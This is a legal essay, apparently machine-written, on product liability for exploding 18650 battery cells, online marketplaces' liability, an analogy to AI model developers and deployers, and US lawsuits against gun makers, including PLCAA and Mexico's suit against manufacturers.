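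B.D., a minor in Indiana, lost on very similar facts. His stepfather had bought a Samsung cell at a vape shop, and it exploded in B.D.'s pocket, leaving him in hospital for three weeks and in need of a skin graft. The Seventh Circuit agreed that Samsung had deliberately served the Indiana market, but only with cells inside packs, which reached people there in laptops and power tools. Unknown third parties had brought in the loose cells. The judges compared Samsung to a carmaker that sells a model in a state only to police departments, and doubted that an ordinary driver hurt in one could sue the carmaker there.

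The two courts disagreed mainly about how to describe the product. The court in the Texas case treated a loose 18650 cell as the same product as one in a pack. The Seventh Circuit thought a pack maker creates "a different product" by adding the circuit board and other safeguards. It also gave Samsung credit for trying to keep loose cells away from consumers.

Those efforts also decided another case. James Ethridge, a Texan, bought a Samsung cell on Amazon in 2018, and it exploded in his pocket a year later. In May 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, held that he could sue Samsung in Texas. In December it withdrew that opinion and ruled for Samsung. The new opinion, *Ethridge v. Samsung SDI Company, Limited* (2025), explains that the judges had since read the *B.D.* ruling, gone back through the record and found a sworn description of how Samsung vets its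 buyers. Samsung's lawyers had barely mentioned that description.

The Minnesota Court of Appeals ruled the other way in *Peters v. Samsung SDI Co., Ltd* (2025). Shawn Peters had bought his cell from a vape shop in late 2019 and suffered severe burns in January 2020. Samsung had shipped about 2.9 million cells, in sealed packs, to three Minnesota manufacturers. Peters had evidence that Samsung had known of the vaping trade since 2016 and that its internal investigations had confirmed that US vape shops were selling its cells. The judges had to accept this evidence as true at that stage, and they let the lawsuit continue. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to review either Ethridge's case or Peters's, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies 2 Petitions In Exploding Vape Cases Against Battery Makers* (2026). Whether a burned vaper can sue the maker in their home state therefore still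 depends on the state and the court.

The Seventh Circuit's approach gives manufacturers a good reason to vet their customers, but vetting seems more relevant to whether Samsung took reasonable care than to whether an Indiana court has jurisdiction over the company. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Product Use Restrictions as a Bar to Personal Jurisdiction* also disputes the Seventh Circuit's view that the loose cells reached Indiana through a separate stream of commerce.

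None of these rulings decides whether a manufacturer is liable. In *B.D.*, the judges decided only that Indiana was the wrong place to sue, although Tobacco Reporter's *Samsung SDI Avoids Liability in Vape Battery Explosion Case* said the ruling had "cleared" the company of liability. The Texas justices likewise did not decide whether Morgan had misused the cell or whether that mattered. An American could still sue Samsung SDI in South Korea, but that would be slow and expensive.

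### Verdicts on the merits

Juries have decided fault in some cases, and local sellers have been easier to sue than foreign cell makers. Michael Hoce lost several teeth when a cell burst in a vaping device he had assembled from separate parts. Morris, Manning & Martin's *Defending E-Cigarette Claims* (2018) reports that a Florida jury assigned 100% of the fault to the shop that sold him the cell. The jury awarded him $2 million for pain and suffering and $47,800 for medical expenses, and the shop appealed. Another jury awarded a man $2.3 million against a distributor, Lightfire Holdings, after a battery exploded in his mouth. According to Neural IT's *E-Cigarette Explosion Victim Wins $2.3M*, his lawyers argued that Lightfire had failed to warn customers about an unprotected battery.

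Jordan Brewer won the largest award against a Samsung company, about $10.8 million, without a judge or jury having to decide whether the battery was defective. He won the Georgia case because Samsung Electronics America never answered his complaint. A judge set the judgment aside, but an appeals court restored it in June 2025, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported. SamMobile, a news site for Samsung customers, points out that Brewer had sued the wrong Samsung company, since Samsung SDI had made the battery.

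A court has refused to dismiss a claim for punitive damages against Samsung SDI before trial, according to *Court Denies Electronics Giant Samsung SDI's Attempt to Dismiss Punitive Damages* by Bentley & More, the plaintiff's law firm. The plaintiff alleges that Samsung had known about the vaping trade since January 2016 and had done nothing meaningful about it. He would still have to prove that, but the ruling shows that such knowledge could expose a company to punitive damages, which can multiply an award.

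### When the seller is a website

If the maker is out of reach and the shop has no money, the victim needs somebody else to sue. Strict liability normally extends to every business in the chain of distribution, including retailers that had nothing to do with the design. Online marketplaces have argued that they are not part of that chain.

Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon from a seller called E-Life. She says it exploded several months later and burned her severely. E-Life was a made-up name used by Lenoge Technology, a Hong Kong company that never appeared in court. Amazon had stored the battery in its warehouse, taken her payment and shipped it in an Amazon package, but said that Lenoge was the seller.

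In *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020), the California Court of Appeal held that Amazon could be strictly liable. The court reasoned that Amazon might be the only company an injured customer could reach, and that it could press its sellers for safer goods. Amazon could also pass the cost on, since its contracts already required sellers to cover claims over their products. Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them, did not shield Amazon, because Bolger was suing over Amazon's own part in the sale. The ruling revived her lawsuit but awarded her no money, and she still had to prove the battery was defective.

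Courts in other states have reached different conclusions about when Amazon counts as a seller. In a Texas case that Courthouse News covered, a woman named McMillan sued over a remote control she had bought on Amazon from a seller in China, who never responded to the lawsuit. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2021 that Amazon was not a seller because it had never owned the remote. Louisiana's highest court took a view closer to California's in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana had asked it about a charger for 18650 cells that a third party had sold through Amazon's warehouses. The Louisiana high court answered that Amazon could count as a seller without owning the goods if it had physical custody of them and controlled the sale and delivery.

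Minnesota's supreme court may be the next to decide whether Amazon is strictly liable for a third party's phone battery. The Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, asked it that question in April 2026. Insurance Business' *Amazon faces strict liability test after defective battery sparks $3.9M fire* reports that the lower court had sided with Amazon. The Eighth Circuit noted that Minnesota's last significant case on a retailer's strict liability was from 1970.

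Ownership is an easy test to apply, but it lets a company do almost everything a shop does without a shop's responsibilities. The Californian approach is less predictable but seems fairer to customers like Bolger. Etemad and Kilger (2026), in *Platform Liability Is Expanding*, advise marketplaces that the more of a sale they handle, the more likely a court is to treat them as part of the chain of distribution.

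Federal regulators have taken a similar view of Amazon's warehouse service. In November 2026, a federal court in Maryland dismissed Amazon's challenge to CPSC orders covering more than 400,000 hazardous products. Amazon says it has already carried out many of the agency's requirements, according to Dow Jones' *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026). The orders concern Amazon's duties under federal safety law and don't entitle injured customers to damages.

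### AI models as components

An AI developer often sells access to a model that another company, the deployer, builds into its own service, such as a bank's tool for answering customers' questions. The deployer adds instructions, data and filters, much as a pack maker adds a circuit board. If the bank leaves out an ordinary filter and a customer loses money, the rule for component makers would favour the developer. A model that gives dangerous answers even in a carefully built service is more like a cell that bursts inside a good pack.

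Developers also disown certain uses, usually in their terms of service, which might forbid deployers to use a model for medical diagnosis. The Samsung cases suggest that such a ban protects a developer more if the developer enforces it. Samsung turned buyers away, and two federal appeals courts counted that in its favour. LG's statement that it had never authorised sales to consumers did not help it in Texas. These rulings were about jurisdiction, but a jury deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would probably consider the same facts.

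The analogy is weakest after the sale. Samsung can't tell when somebody takes a cell out of a pack, and it can't switch the cell off. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can often see what customers are doing with it, warn them and close their accounts. If it learns in March that a deployer is using the model for diagnosis, and a patient is harmed in June, it can't say that the product was out of its control.

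That control has limits. Developers may promise business customers not to read their data, and a harmful request can look just like a harmless one. A developer might also decide to monitor less so that it would know less, but this would be risky because negligence covers what a company should have known as well as what it knew.

Some developers give up this control by releasing a model openly, so that anyone can download, modify and run it on their own computers. Others can then remove the safeguards or offer the model under a new name, as the re-wrappers do with cells. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group that supported Samsung in the *Peters* case, described the loose cell as "jailbroken", a word people also use for getting around an AI model's restrictions.

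The developer of an open model resembles Samsung in that it can't recall the copies. But it would struggle to use Samsung's best argument, that the company tried to keep loose cells away from the public, because an open release gives the model to anybody who wants it. A list of forbidden uses in the licence is closer to LG's website warning than to Samsung's application form.

The developer might have a better argument about alteration than the battery manufacturer. A vape shop usually sells the cell unaltered, perhaps in a new wrapper, whereas somebody who retrains a model to write convincing scam messages has changed how it works. The developer could argue that this person created the danger. The victim could reply that the developer should have expected the retraining, especially if removing the safeguards was cheap and others had already done it to earlier models.

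Deciding whose part failed may also be harder with AI. Shin reportedly testified that every use of lithium-ion cells needs a protective circuit, so a pack without one is plainly faulty. The division of labour between AI developers and deployers is less settled. If a bank's chatbot gives a customer ruinous advice, the bank and the developer can each say that the other should have caught it. Their contract may determine which of them ultimately pays, but it wouldn't normally bind the customer.

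Unlike a burned battery, an AI model isn't destroyed in the accident, so an expert can ask an identical copy the same question a thousand times and count the bad answers. However, a model with access to live data may not behave the same way twice. Whether a jury could infer a defect from an AI agent's unexplained behaviour is a separate question. The developer or deployer usually holds the logs, which would contain much of the evidence, so the customer would need a court order to get them and would have to ask before anyone deleted them.

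## Gun suits over criminal use before 2005

Victims of criminal shootings who sued gun makers faced two difficulties. The gun usually hadn't malfunctioned, unlike a battery that bursts and burns someone, and the maker could blame the criminal who fired it. The victims needed a legal theory that could overcome both.

Victims of gun violence began suing the gun industry in the 1980s. By the late 1990s cities were also suing, in more than thirty cases, to recover what gun violence cost the public. According to Levin and Lytton's *The Contours of Gun Industry Immunity* (2023), no plaintiff has ever won a judgment against a gun manufacturer over a criminal shooting and kept it on appeal. Gun shops have lost several such cases. The courts that ruled for manufacturers did so for differing reasons, and a few courts let claims go ahead.

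### Whether a gun is defective because it shoots well

Guns can have the same kinds of defects as other products. *Gun Torts* (Eggen and Culhane, 2002) cites an Illinois case in which a shotgun's barrel exploded, and the explosion was enough evidence for a jury to find the maker negligent. A plaintiff might also claim that a gun should have had a safety device, such as a lock that would stop a small child from firing it. This is an ordinary design claim because it compares the gun with a safer version that would still shoot.

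A gun lock does not protect people from a robber who has the key. Crime victims therefore tended to make a broader claim, often called category liability, that the maker should not have sold that kind of gun to the public at all. The jury then has no safer version to compare the gun with, and must decide whether the product as a whole does more harm than good.

Olen Kelley was working in a Maryland grocery store when a robber shot him in the chest with a small Rohm revolver. He sued in strict liability, and a federal court asked Maryland's highest court whether state law allowed the claim. In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries, Inc.* (1985), the Maryland court first rejected liability for handguns in general. Buyers expect a handgun to fire bullets with deadly force, so it passes the consumer-expectation test. The court compared a handgun to a car, which is not defective just because somebody can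 run people over with it, but may be defective if its fuel tank explodes in a collision.

The court also refused to use the risk-utility test, which it thought applied only when a product malfunctions. This reasoning is less convincing, because one of the court's examples of a malfunction was a power press that caught a worker's hand, and a press designed without a guard can do that while working exactly as designed. The court had a better reason for its refusal. Maryland's gun laws let people keep and carry handguns for several purposes, and making every handgun maker pay for every criminal shooting would have contradicted those laws.

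The court then made an exception for "Saturday Night Specials", cheap, badly made handguns with short barrels. It thought these guns were too inaccurate and unreliable for the police, for sport or for self-defence, while their low price and small size suited criminals. Federal law already restricted their import. The court reasoned that the makers knew or should have known that their customers would mainly use the guns for crime, so they were more at fault than an innocent victim. It compared them to a company in a Michigan case that marketed slingshots directly to children, who were likely to misuse them.

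The court accepted that no existing theory of strict liability covered these guns, and created a new one. The new theory applied to everyone in the chain of sale, including the shop. It required that the shooting be a crime and that the victim had not taken part in it.

Kelley's victory had little practical effect. Levin and Lytton report that the plaintiffs abandoned the case before trial and that Maryland's legislature overturned the rule. The rule would also have been hard to apply. The court admitted that "Saturday Night Special" had no clear definition and left juries to consider the gun's price, size, accuracy and quality. A company making a fairly cheap, fairly small revolver could not have known in advance whether its gun counted as one.

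Eggen and Culhane wanted courts to try again with a test for "manifestly unreasonable" designs. The test would impose liability for only some types of gun, but a jury would still have to decide whether a product that worked properly should have been on sale.

### The California statute

In July 1993 Gian Luigi Ferri killed eight people and wounded six in a San Francisco office building before killing himself. Two of his three guns were TEC-DC9s, semi-automatic assault pistols made by the Florida company Navegar. He had bought them from licensed dealers in Nevada, using what looked like a valid Nevada driver's licence, and had added trigger devices that made them fire in rapid bursts.

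Survivors and relatives of the dead sued Navegar for negligence. They argued that the gun was well suited to mass killing and had no legitimate civilian use, so a careful company would not have sold it to the general public. But under a 1983 California statute, a gun's design was not defective merely because its benefits did not outweigh its potential to injure people when fired. The plaintiffs said the statute was irrelevant because they were suing over careless conduct and had never called the gun defective.

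The California Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Merrill v. Navegar, Inc* (2001). To decide whether Navegar had been careless in selling the gun, a jury would have to weigh the same risks and benefits that the statute barred it from weighing. Otherwise, any plaintiff could avoid the statute by leaving out the word "defective". The statute still allowed claims that a maker should have chosen a safer design, but these plaintiffs had not proposed one. The court also suggested that a victim might still be able to sue a shop for selling a gun to somebody who was obviously drunk.

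Justice Werdegar dissented. She thought Navegar could lawfully make the gun but should have sold it only to buyers with a proper use for it, such as the police and the army. There was evidence that Navegar's managers knew the gun attracted criminals. Its marketing director had told the *New York Times* that he was "kind of flattered" when the police condemned the gun, because the publicity increased sales.

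Her distinction between making a product and choosing its buyers is sound in general. A drug company, for example, may supply morphine to hospitals but not to anyone who asks. The distinction is harder to apply to the TEC-DC9, because the plaintiffs said no civilian should have been able to buy one. For civilian buyers, that is very close to saying the product should not exist.

The plaintiffs also pointed to Navegar's advertising, though they had told the trial judge that their negligence claim did not depend on it. One brochure for retailers called the company's weapons "as tough as your toughest customer", and some promotional material promised a finish that resisted fingerprints. The court found no evidence that Ferri had seen either claim, and he had never asked for the gun by name. The court contrasted him with a doctor in an earlier case who had prescribed an antibiotic by name after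 visits from drug salesmen. A jury in that case could reasonably infer that the marketing had influenced the doctor.

California later repealed the statute, which removed the main basis for the decision. Plaintiffs would still face the problem of proving that an advertisement influenced a particular killer.

### Negligent marketing and distribution

A plaintiff who alleges negligent marketing claims that the maker sells through distributors and shops that let guns reach criminals. One common route is the straw purchase, in which someone with a clean record buys a gun for someone else. The plaintiff can accept that the gun is sound and that most people may buy it.

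The leading case began in 1995, when relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers in a New York federal court. Stephen Fox joined them after a friend shot him and left him permanently disabled. The police never found the gun, and the friend could not remember how he got it. Other evidence suggested that he had bought it from someone who was selling out of a car and said the gun came from the South.

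Seven plaintiffs eventually went to trial against 25 manufacturers. The jury found that 15 of them had distributed their guns carelessly, but awarded damages only against three, for the injuries to Fox and his mother. The award was $4 million in total. Since nobody knew who had made the gun, each company owed a part of that sum equal to its share of the national handgun market:

- Taurus, with 6.80%, owed $272,000.
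- Beretta, with 6.03%, owed $241,000.
- American Arms, with 0.23%, owed $9,000.

The federal appeals court then asked New York's highest court whether the makers had owed Fox a duty of care and whether damages could be divided by market share. In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals answered no to both.

The court held that foreseeable harm alone does not create a duty of care. People generally have no duty to control what others do, even when they could. The exceptions depend on the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, such as employer and employee, or with the victim, such as landlord and tenant. The court cited an earlier case in which a landlord had failed to repair the locks on a building's doors, and an attacker dragged a passer-by in from the street. A tenant might have been able to sue, but the landlord had no duty to protect the millions of people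 who use the city's pavements.

The court thought Fox was like the passer-by. A gun maker sells to a distributor, the distributor sells to a shop, and the shop's customer may resell the gun or lose it to a thief. One of the original plaintiffs was the widow of a man shot with a revolver that had been stolen in a burglary two weeks earlier. The revolver's owner had held it lawfully, so stricter rules for dealers would probably not have saved her husband. In Fox's case, there was no proof that the gun had passed through a dealer whom a more careful maker would have refused to supply.

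The court had allowed market-share liability earlier for the drug DES. Many companies had made the same drug in the same way, and the injuries appeared so long afterwards that patients could not tell whose pills had caused them. Guns differ from one another, and companies sell them in different ways. A company's market share depends on how many guns it sells, not on how carefully it sells them. Under the trial court's formula, a careful company with Taurus's sales would have owed about thirty times as much as a reckless one with American Arms' sales.

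The Court of Appeals also observed that even a successful plaintiff should probably recover only in proportion to the extra risk from careless marketing. The trial judge had put that risk at 33% but had made the companies pay as if it were 100%. Proportional damages would have cut what Beretta owed to about $80,000.

The *Hamilton* decision was narrower than its result suggests, because the court said a duty might arise on different evidence. A lower New York court later distinguished *Hamilton* in *Williams v. Beemiller*. According to New York Appellate Digest, the lower court reasoned that the *Hamilton* plaintiffs could not connect specific gun makers with the criminals.

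### Public nuisance

Cities mostly relied on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the general public shares. Typical examples are fumes drifting over a neighbourhood and explosives stored near houses. The theory appealed to cities because they could sue over the whole flow of illegal guns without tracing the gun used in each shooting.

Chicago banned handguns, but its residents could buy them in the suburbs. In 1998 the city and Cook County sued manufacturers, distributors and suburban shops. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the city sought $433 million. In their complaint, the city and county described undercover police operations at the shops and alleged that the shops sold guns even when a buyer's words or behaviour showed that the buyer intended to use the gun illegally. They also accused the manufacturers of oversupplying areas where gun laws were weak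 and doing nothing about irresponsible dealers.

The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously dismissed *City of Chicago v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2004). It doubted that there was a public right to be free from the threat that others might commit crimes with lawful products. If there were, it reasoned, people could sue brewers and bars over the danger from drunk drivers, and phone makers over the danger from distracted ones. The court found no Illinois case that recognized a public nuisance when the defendant had neither misused land nor broken a law. It also blamed the harm on "numerous unforeseeable intervening criminal acts by third parties", as quoted in The Washington Times.

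JURIST's *Illinois Supreme Court dismisses gunmaker lawsuits* (2004) shows that the claims against the dealers failed along with those against the makers. It is hard to accept that the crimes were "unforeseeable" to the dealers. In deciding whether to dismiss the suits, the court had to assume that the alleged facts were true, and a dealer who hears a customer hint at a crime can foresee one.

The evidence against the makers was weaker. According to the complaint, 20 of them accounted for 48.3% of the guns that federal agents had traced nationwide, although they were 2.8% of the manufacturers in the database. But the complaint did not give their market shares. If they made about half of the country's guns, they would account for about half of the traced guns even if they sold them as carefully as anyone else.

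Other states' courts were more receptive. The Ohio Supreme Court let a similar suit proceed in *Cincinnati v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp* (2002). In *City of Gary Ex Rel. King v. Smith & Wesson Corp* (2003), the Indiana Supreme Court held that the city of Gary had a valid claim against certain sales practices of makers, wholesalers and dealers. Gary alleged that the makers had knowingly taken part in a distribution system that supplied criminals and juveniles. In a later appeal, *Smith & Wesson Corp. v. City of Gary*, an Indiana court summarised the 2003 ruling as holding that lawful conduct can be a public nuisance, which the Illinois judges had been unwilling to hold.

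More than a third of the handguns that authorities recovered from local crimes between 1997 and 2000 (764 of 2,136) had come through the dealers Gary was suing, according to The Indiana Citizen. In 2024 Indiana's legislature gave the state attorney general the sole right to bring such cases and applied the law back to August 1999, when Gary sued. An appeals court ordered the suit's dismissal in December 2025. The state supreme court declined to intervene in May 2026, according to Indiana Public Media's *Gary’s 27-year lawsuit against gun industry dies with Indiana Supreme Court decision* (2026). The suit had survived several earlier attempts to end it but never reached a trial, so no jury considered the evidence about the dealers.

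### The policy argument

The gun industry's main argument is that suits over criminal use are unfair to makers. NSSF (2026), the industry's trade association, welcomed the end of the Gary case because the city had tried to hold makers responsible for the crimes of "unrelated and remote third parties". Makers may sell only to licensed businesses and collectors, and licensed dealers must run background checks on their customers. A maker that follows these rules can reasonably ask what else it should have done. The industry also said that legislatures should decide on any fundamental change to the gun trade. The New York judges were sympathetic to this argument because illegal gun sales were already being debated in national politics.

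The plaintiffs replied that makers could do a lot at little cost. Federal data for 1998 showed that 1,020 of about 83,200 dealers, or 1.2%, had sold over 57% of the crime guns traced to current dealers. When federal agents trace a gun, they often ask the maker which distributor bought it. The plaintiffs' experts thought makers could use these requests to identify the dealers that sold the most crime guns and stop selling to the distributors that supplied them.

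The New York Court of Appeals did not think this was realistic. Agents do not tell the maker why they are tracing a gun or what they find. A shop might also have many traces because it sells many guns, or because thieves have robbed it. Even the plaintiffs' own law-enforcement experts agreed that makers should not investigate trafficking themselves, since doing so could disrupt criminal cases and endanger undercover officers.

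These are good objections to requiring gun makers to do detective work, but they do not rule out simpler measures. Gary asked for an order that could have made the companies stop supplying shops that had a record of illegal sales, according to The Conversation's *Gary, Indiana’s lawsuit against gunmakers is shot down by a new law*. A maker could use official findings to identify those shops. Smith & Wesson also agreed in a 2000 settlement with the federal government to change how it designed, distributed and sold its guns, which suggests at least one large maker considered such changes possible. Most of the changes never happened, because the company changed hands and the next administration did not enforce the agreement.

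Eggen and Culhane rejected the idea that courts should wait for legislatures to act. They described guns as one of the least regulated dangerous products in the country, and argued that injury law has long filled gaps in regulation. Victims often cannot recover anything from the shooter, who may be unknown or have no money, so they bear the cost themselves unless the gun's maker pays.

Thirty-four states passed laws protecting the gun industry from suits over criminal misuse, and in 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), which bars most such suits nationwide. It is therefore hard to know how the case law would have developed without these laws. Levin and Lytton point out that opioid makers won all but one of the early suits against them before judges, but later paid billions of dollars as plaintiffs gathered more evidence and refined their theories. They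 do not claim that gun suits would have gone the same way, or that winning them would have reduced violence.

### The facts that moved courts

Four kinds of fact made a claim against a maker more or less likely to survive.

- Knowledge of a particular risk counted for much more than knowing that criminals use guns. The New York court said that a maker might have a duty to stop supplying a distributor if it knew, or had reason to know, that the distributor was regularly selling large numbers of guns to traffickers. It cited a chemical company that had sold ingredients to a retailer, knowing that the retailer would put them into illegal firecracker kits.
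- Control over the channel helped plaintiffs if it extended to the sales that did the harm. The makers in *Hamilton* could influence their distributors' prices and displays, but the court wanted proof that they had been in a realistic position to prevent the shooting.
- A feasible precaution had to be likely to stop criminals without stopping many lawful sales. The *Hamilton* plaintiffs proposed selling only through established shops and keeping guns away from dealers who sold at unregulated gun shows. The court objected that this would also exclude responsible dealers, and that nobody had shown that those classes of dealer supplied more crime guns.
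- The number of hands between maker and victim affected both blame and proof. Shops were easier to sue because they dealt with the buyer directly and had often broken a federal rule in making the sale. A maker can be almost as close. In 2011 Kahr Arms paid $600,000 to settle a claim that it had let employees take guns without serial numbers out of its own factory, one of which somebody later used in a shooting.

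## The 2005 immunity statute for gun makers and its exceptions

PLCAA, the 2005 federal statute, requires courts to dismiss most suits against gun makers over criminal shootings, even if the company was careless. A claim can therefore fail today even if it has every fact that impressed judges before 2005. The statute also required courts to dismiss any such suit pending on 26 October 2005, according to the text published by GovInfo, the federal government's online law library. A victim can proceed only if the case fits one of six exceptions.

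### What the statute bars

PLCAA protects licensed gun manufacturers, importers, dealers, ammunition sellers and their trade associations. It covers claims over guns, ammunition and parts that have moved in interstate or foreign trade, whether the plaintiff wants damages, a fine or a court order.

The statute applies only if the harm resulted from "criminal or unlawful misuse" of the product. A hunter using a rifle lawfully can still sue if it bursts and injures him. Unlawful misuse means breaking any statute, ordinance or regulation on the use of guns, including one that carries only a civil penalty. The statute does not define criminal misuse, and courts have not required a conviction.

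Plaintiffs have argued that the statute does not bar suits when the company was partly to blame, because one of its stated purposes is to stop suits over harm "solely caused" by criminals. But its operative part covers any harm "resulting from" misuse, and courts have followed that wording. In *Gustafson v. Springfield, Inc.*, Justice Mundy (2025) of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court pointed out that the plaintiffs' reading would make some of the exceptions pointless. If the statute protected only blameless companies, Congress would not have needed an exception for companies that knowingly break gun laws.

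### The six exceptions

- If a court has convicted someone of supplying a gun knowing that the recipient would use it in a serious crime, a person directly harmed by that crime can sue the supplier.
- A victim can sue a seller for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a gun to someone the seller should realise is likely to hurt somebody, such as a customer who is threatening his neighbour. The same exception covers negligence per se, a rule that treats breaking a safety law as carelessness.
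- A victim can sue a maker or seller that knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Lawyers call this the predicate exception.
- A plaintiff can sue for breach of contract or warranty in connection with the purchase, for instance if a shop sold a used gun as new.
- An injured person can sue over a defect in design or manufacture if someone was using the gun in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. This exception doesn't apply if a "volitional act that constituted a criminal offense" fired the gun.
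- The US Attorney General can enforce federal gun laws.

An exception to PLCAA only lets the case continue. The plaintiff must still win under ordinary state law, so a New York plaintiff might qualify for an exception but lose because the maker owed no duty of care.

### A foreseeable mistake that was also a crime

In March 2016 a 14-year-old boy in Pennsylvania was handling a Springfield Armory pistol with the magazine removed. He thought it was unloaded, but a round was still in the chamber. He pulled the trigger and killed his friend J.R. Gustafson, who was 13.

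J.R.'s parents sued Springfield and the shop that sold the pistol. They said the gun should have had a feature to stop it from firing without the magazine, according to JURIST's *Pennsylvania appeals court rules gun industry protection law unconstitutional* (2020). In their complaint, quoted in PAABlog's *Gustafson v. Springfield*, they also said that nothing on the pistol adequately warned the boy about the remaining round. These are ordinary product claims, much like those over pressure cookers that let people open the lid too soon. The companies did not dispute that the claim fitted the first half of the defect exception, which covers reasonably foreseeable use.

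The defendants relied on the second half of the exception. A juvenile court had found that the boy committed involuntary manslaughter. J.R.'s parents argued that a juvenile offence was not a "criminal offense" and that the boy had not chosen to fire the gun, because he believed it was empty. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected both arguments in March 2025. Justice Mundy reasoned that the act was criminal in nature regardless of which court dealt with it, and that the boy had chosen to pull the trigger even though he did not intend to shoot anyone. Under the statute, his act was therefore the "sole proximate cause" of the death, whatever the pistol's design.

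This is a natural reading of the text, and the Illinois Supreme Court had reached the same result in a nearly identical case in 2009. But it makes the maker's liability depend on how badly the user behaved, even when the maker could have predicted the behaviour, so a maker can be immune when a teenager fires its gun but face a defect claim when a toddler does. In a California case that Mundy distinguished, a three-year-old found his father's pistol in the car and shot his father in the back. The father had allegedly broken the law by storing the gun carelessly, but the court held that this crime was too remote from the firing to defeat his product claim.

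The Gustafsons also argued that PLCAA was unconstitutional. A three-judge appeals panel agreed in 2020, but the court withdrew that decision and reheard the case with nine judges. Seven of the nine thought PLCAA barred the suit and five thought the statute was constitutional, yet five voted to revive the suit, for different reasons. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court then held that Congress could pass the statute under its power over interstate commerce, and that the statute did not take over the states' own lawmaking.

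The parents asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. According to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch* (2025), Springfield replied that every federal appeals court and state high court to consider such challenges had upheld the statute. On 15 December 2025 the Court declined the parents' request, and the dismissal became final (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025).

### Which laws count under the predicate exception

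PLCAA gives two examples of violations that trigger the predicate exception. The first is falsifying sales records or helping a buyer lie about a purchase. The second is helping to sell a gun to someone the company has reasonable cause to believe is legally barred from owning one.

*Williams v. Beemiller* fits these examples well. The plaintiffs alleged that in one transaction in Ohio, a dealer had sold a trafficker 87 handguns, including the one later used to shoot a student. In 2012, a New York appeals court let the plaintiffs sue the dealer, the distributor and the manufacturer because they had alleged knowing violations of federal gun-sale laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025).

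It is harder to say whether a general law counts as "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns. New York City relied on a criminal nuisance statute that did not mention guns, and argued that any law that could be applied to gun sales was enough. The gun companies argued that the exception covered only laws that expressly regulate their industry. In 2008 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, took a position in between. It held that a general law could count if courts had already applied it to gun sales or if it clearly concerned them, but that the nuisance statute met neither condition. The federal appeals court for California also ruled that California's nuisance law did not count. An Indiana court had ruled in 2007 that Indiana's did, which helped the city of Gary's suit to continue.

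The most successful use of a general law came after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, where the killer used a Bushmaster semi-automatic rifle. In *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International*, victims' families sued under Connecticut's law against unfair trade practices. They claimed that the rifle's advertising promoted it for "waging war and killing human beings" instead of hunting or self-defence. They also alleged that the killer had dreamed as a child of joining the army and had picked the Bushmaster over other available guns because of its military image.

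The Connecticut Supreme Court let the claim proceed in 2019. It reasoned that states have traditionally used consumer-protection laws to regulate dangerous advertising, so Congress would have expected the exception to cover them. Connecticut courts had already applied the state's consumer-protection law to gun sales, which helped the families under the Second Circuit's test.

Remington, the main defendant, settled for $73 million in 2022, after filing for bankruptcy in 2018 and 2020. The families therefore never had to prove to a jury that the advertising had influenced the killer. The victims in the San Francisco office shooting had lost their case partly for lack of such proof. The settlement is good evidence that PLCAA does not always prevent large payments, but a company near collapse may have reasons to settle that a healthy company lacks.

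### Mexico's suit against the manufacturers

The Mexican government sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor in 2021, mostly for negligence. Mexico issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year, but it said up to 90% of the guns recovered at its crime scenes came from the United States. It wanted the makers to pay for the damage drug cartels did with their guns.

Because PLCAA barred claims based on negligence alone, Mexico argued that the makers had aided and abetted dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers. A person who aids and abets a federal crime is guilty of it, so a maker that helps a dealer break federal gun laws can commit the violation that the predicate exception requires. A trial judge dismissed the suit, but a federal appeals court revived it. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the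 makers.

Justice Elena Kagan began by explaining that aiding and abetting requires a helper to do something to further the crime and to intend the crime to succeed. Failing to stop a crime is rarely enough, unless the person had a separate duty to act. A shopkeeper does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods. Most cases concern help with a particular crime. A plaintiff who alleges help with a whole class of crimes must show that the help was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable".

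She illustrated the test with two earlier cases. In one, a mail-order pharmacy, Direct Sales, sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so this one was buying at least 300 times the normal amount of the drug. The pharmacy gave him special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, even after federal officials warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. The Supreme Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction in 1943.

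The other case was *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which victims of an ISIS attack sued social-media companies. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS supporters were using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and failed to remove those users. The Supreme Court held that this was not aiding and abetting, because the companies had treated ISIS supporters like their billion-plus other users and had at most "stood back and watched".

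Mexico mainly alleged that the makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Court doubted that this alone could be enough, because the makers sold to those dealers on the same terms as to everyone else, whereas the pharmacy in the earlier case had gone out of its way to sell its doctor more morphine.

The Court also thought Mexico had not made the allegation plausible. The makers sold to distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico gave no reason to believe that the makers tracked individual dealers. Its complaint did not identify the guilty dealers either. It cited a 2010 newspaper list of the 12 dealers whose guns turned up most often at Mexican crime scenes, but the article said that sales volume or location might explain the numbers. Mexico's remaining claim was that the makers knew some dealers were breaking the law and could have done more to find them.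 As in *Taamneh*, the Court considered this indifference rather than assistance.

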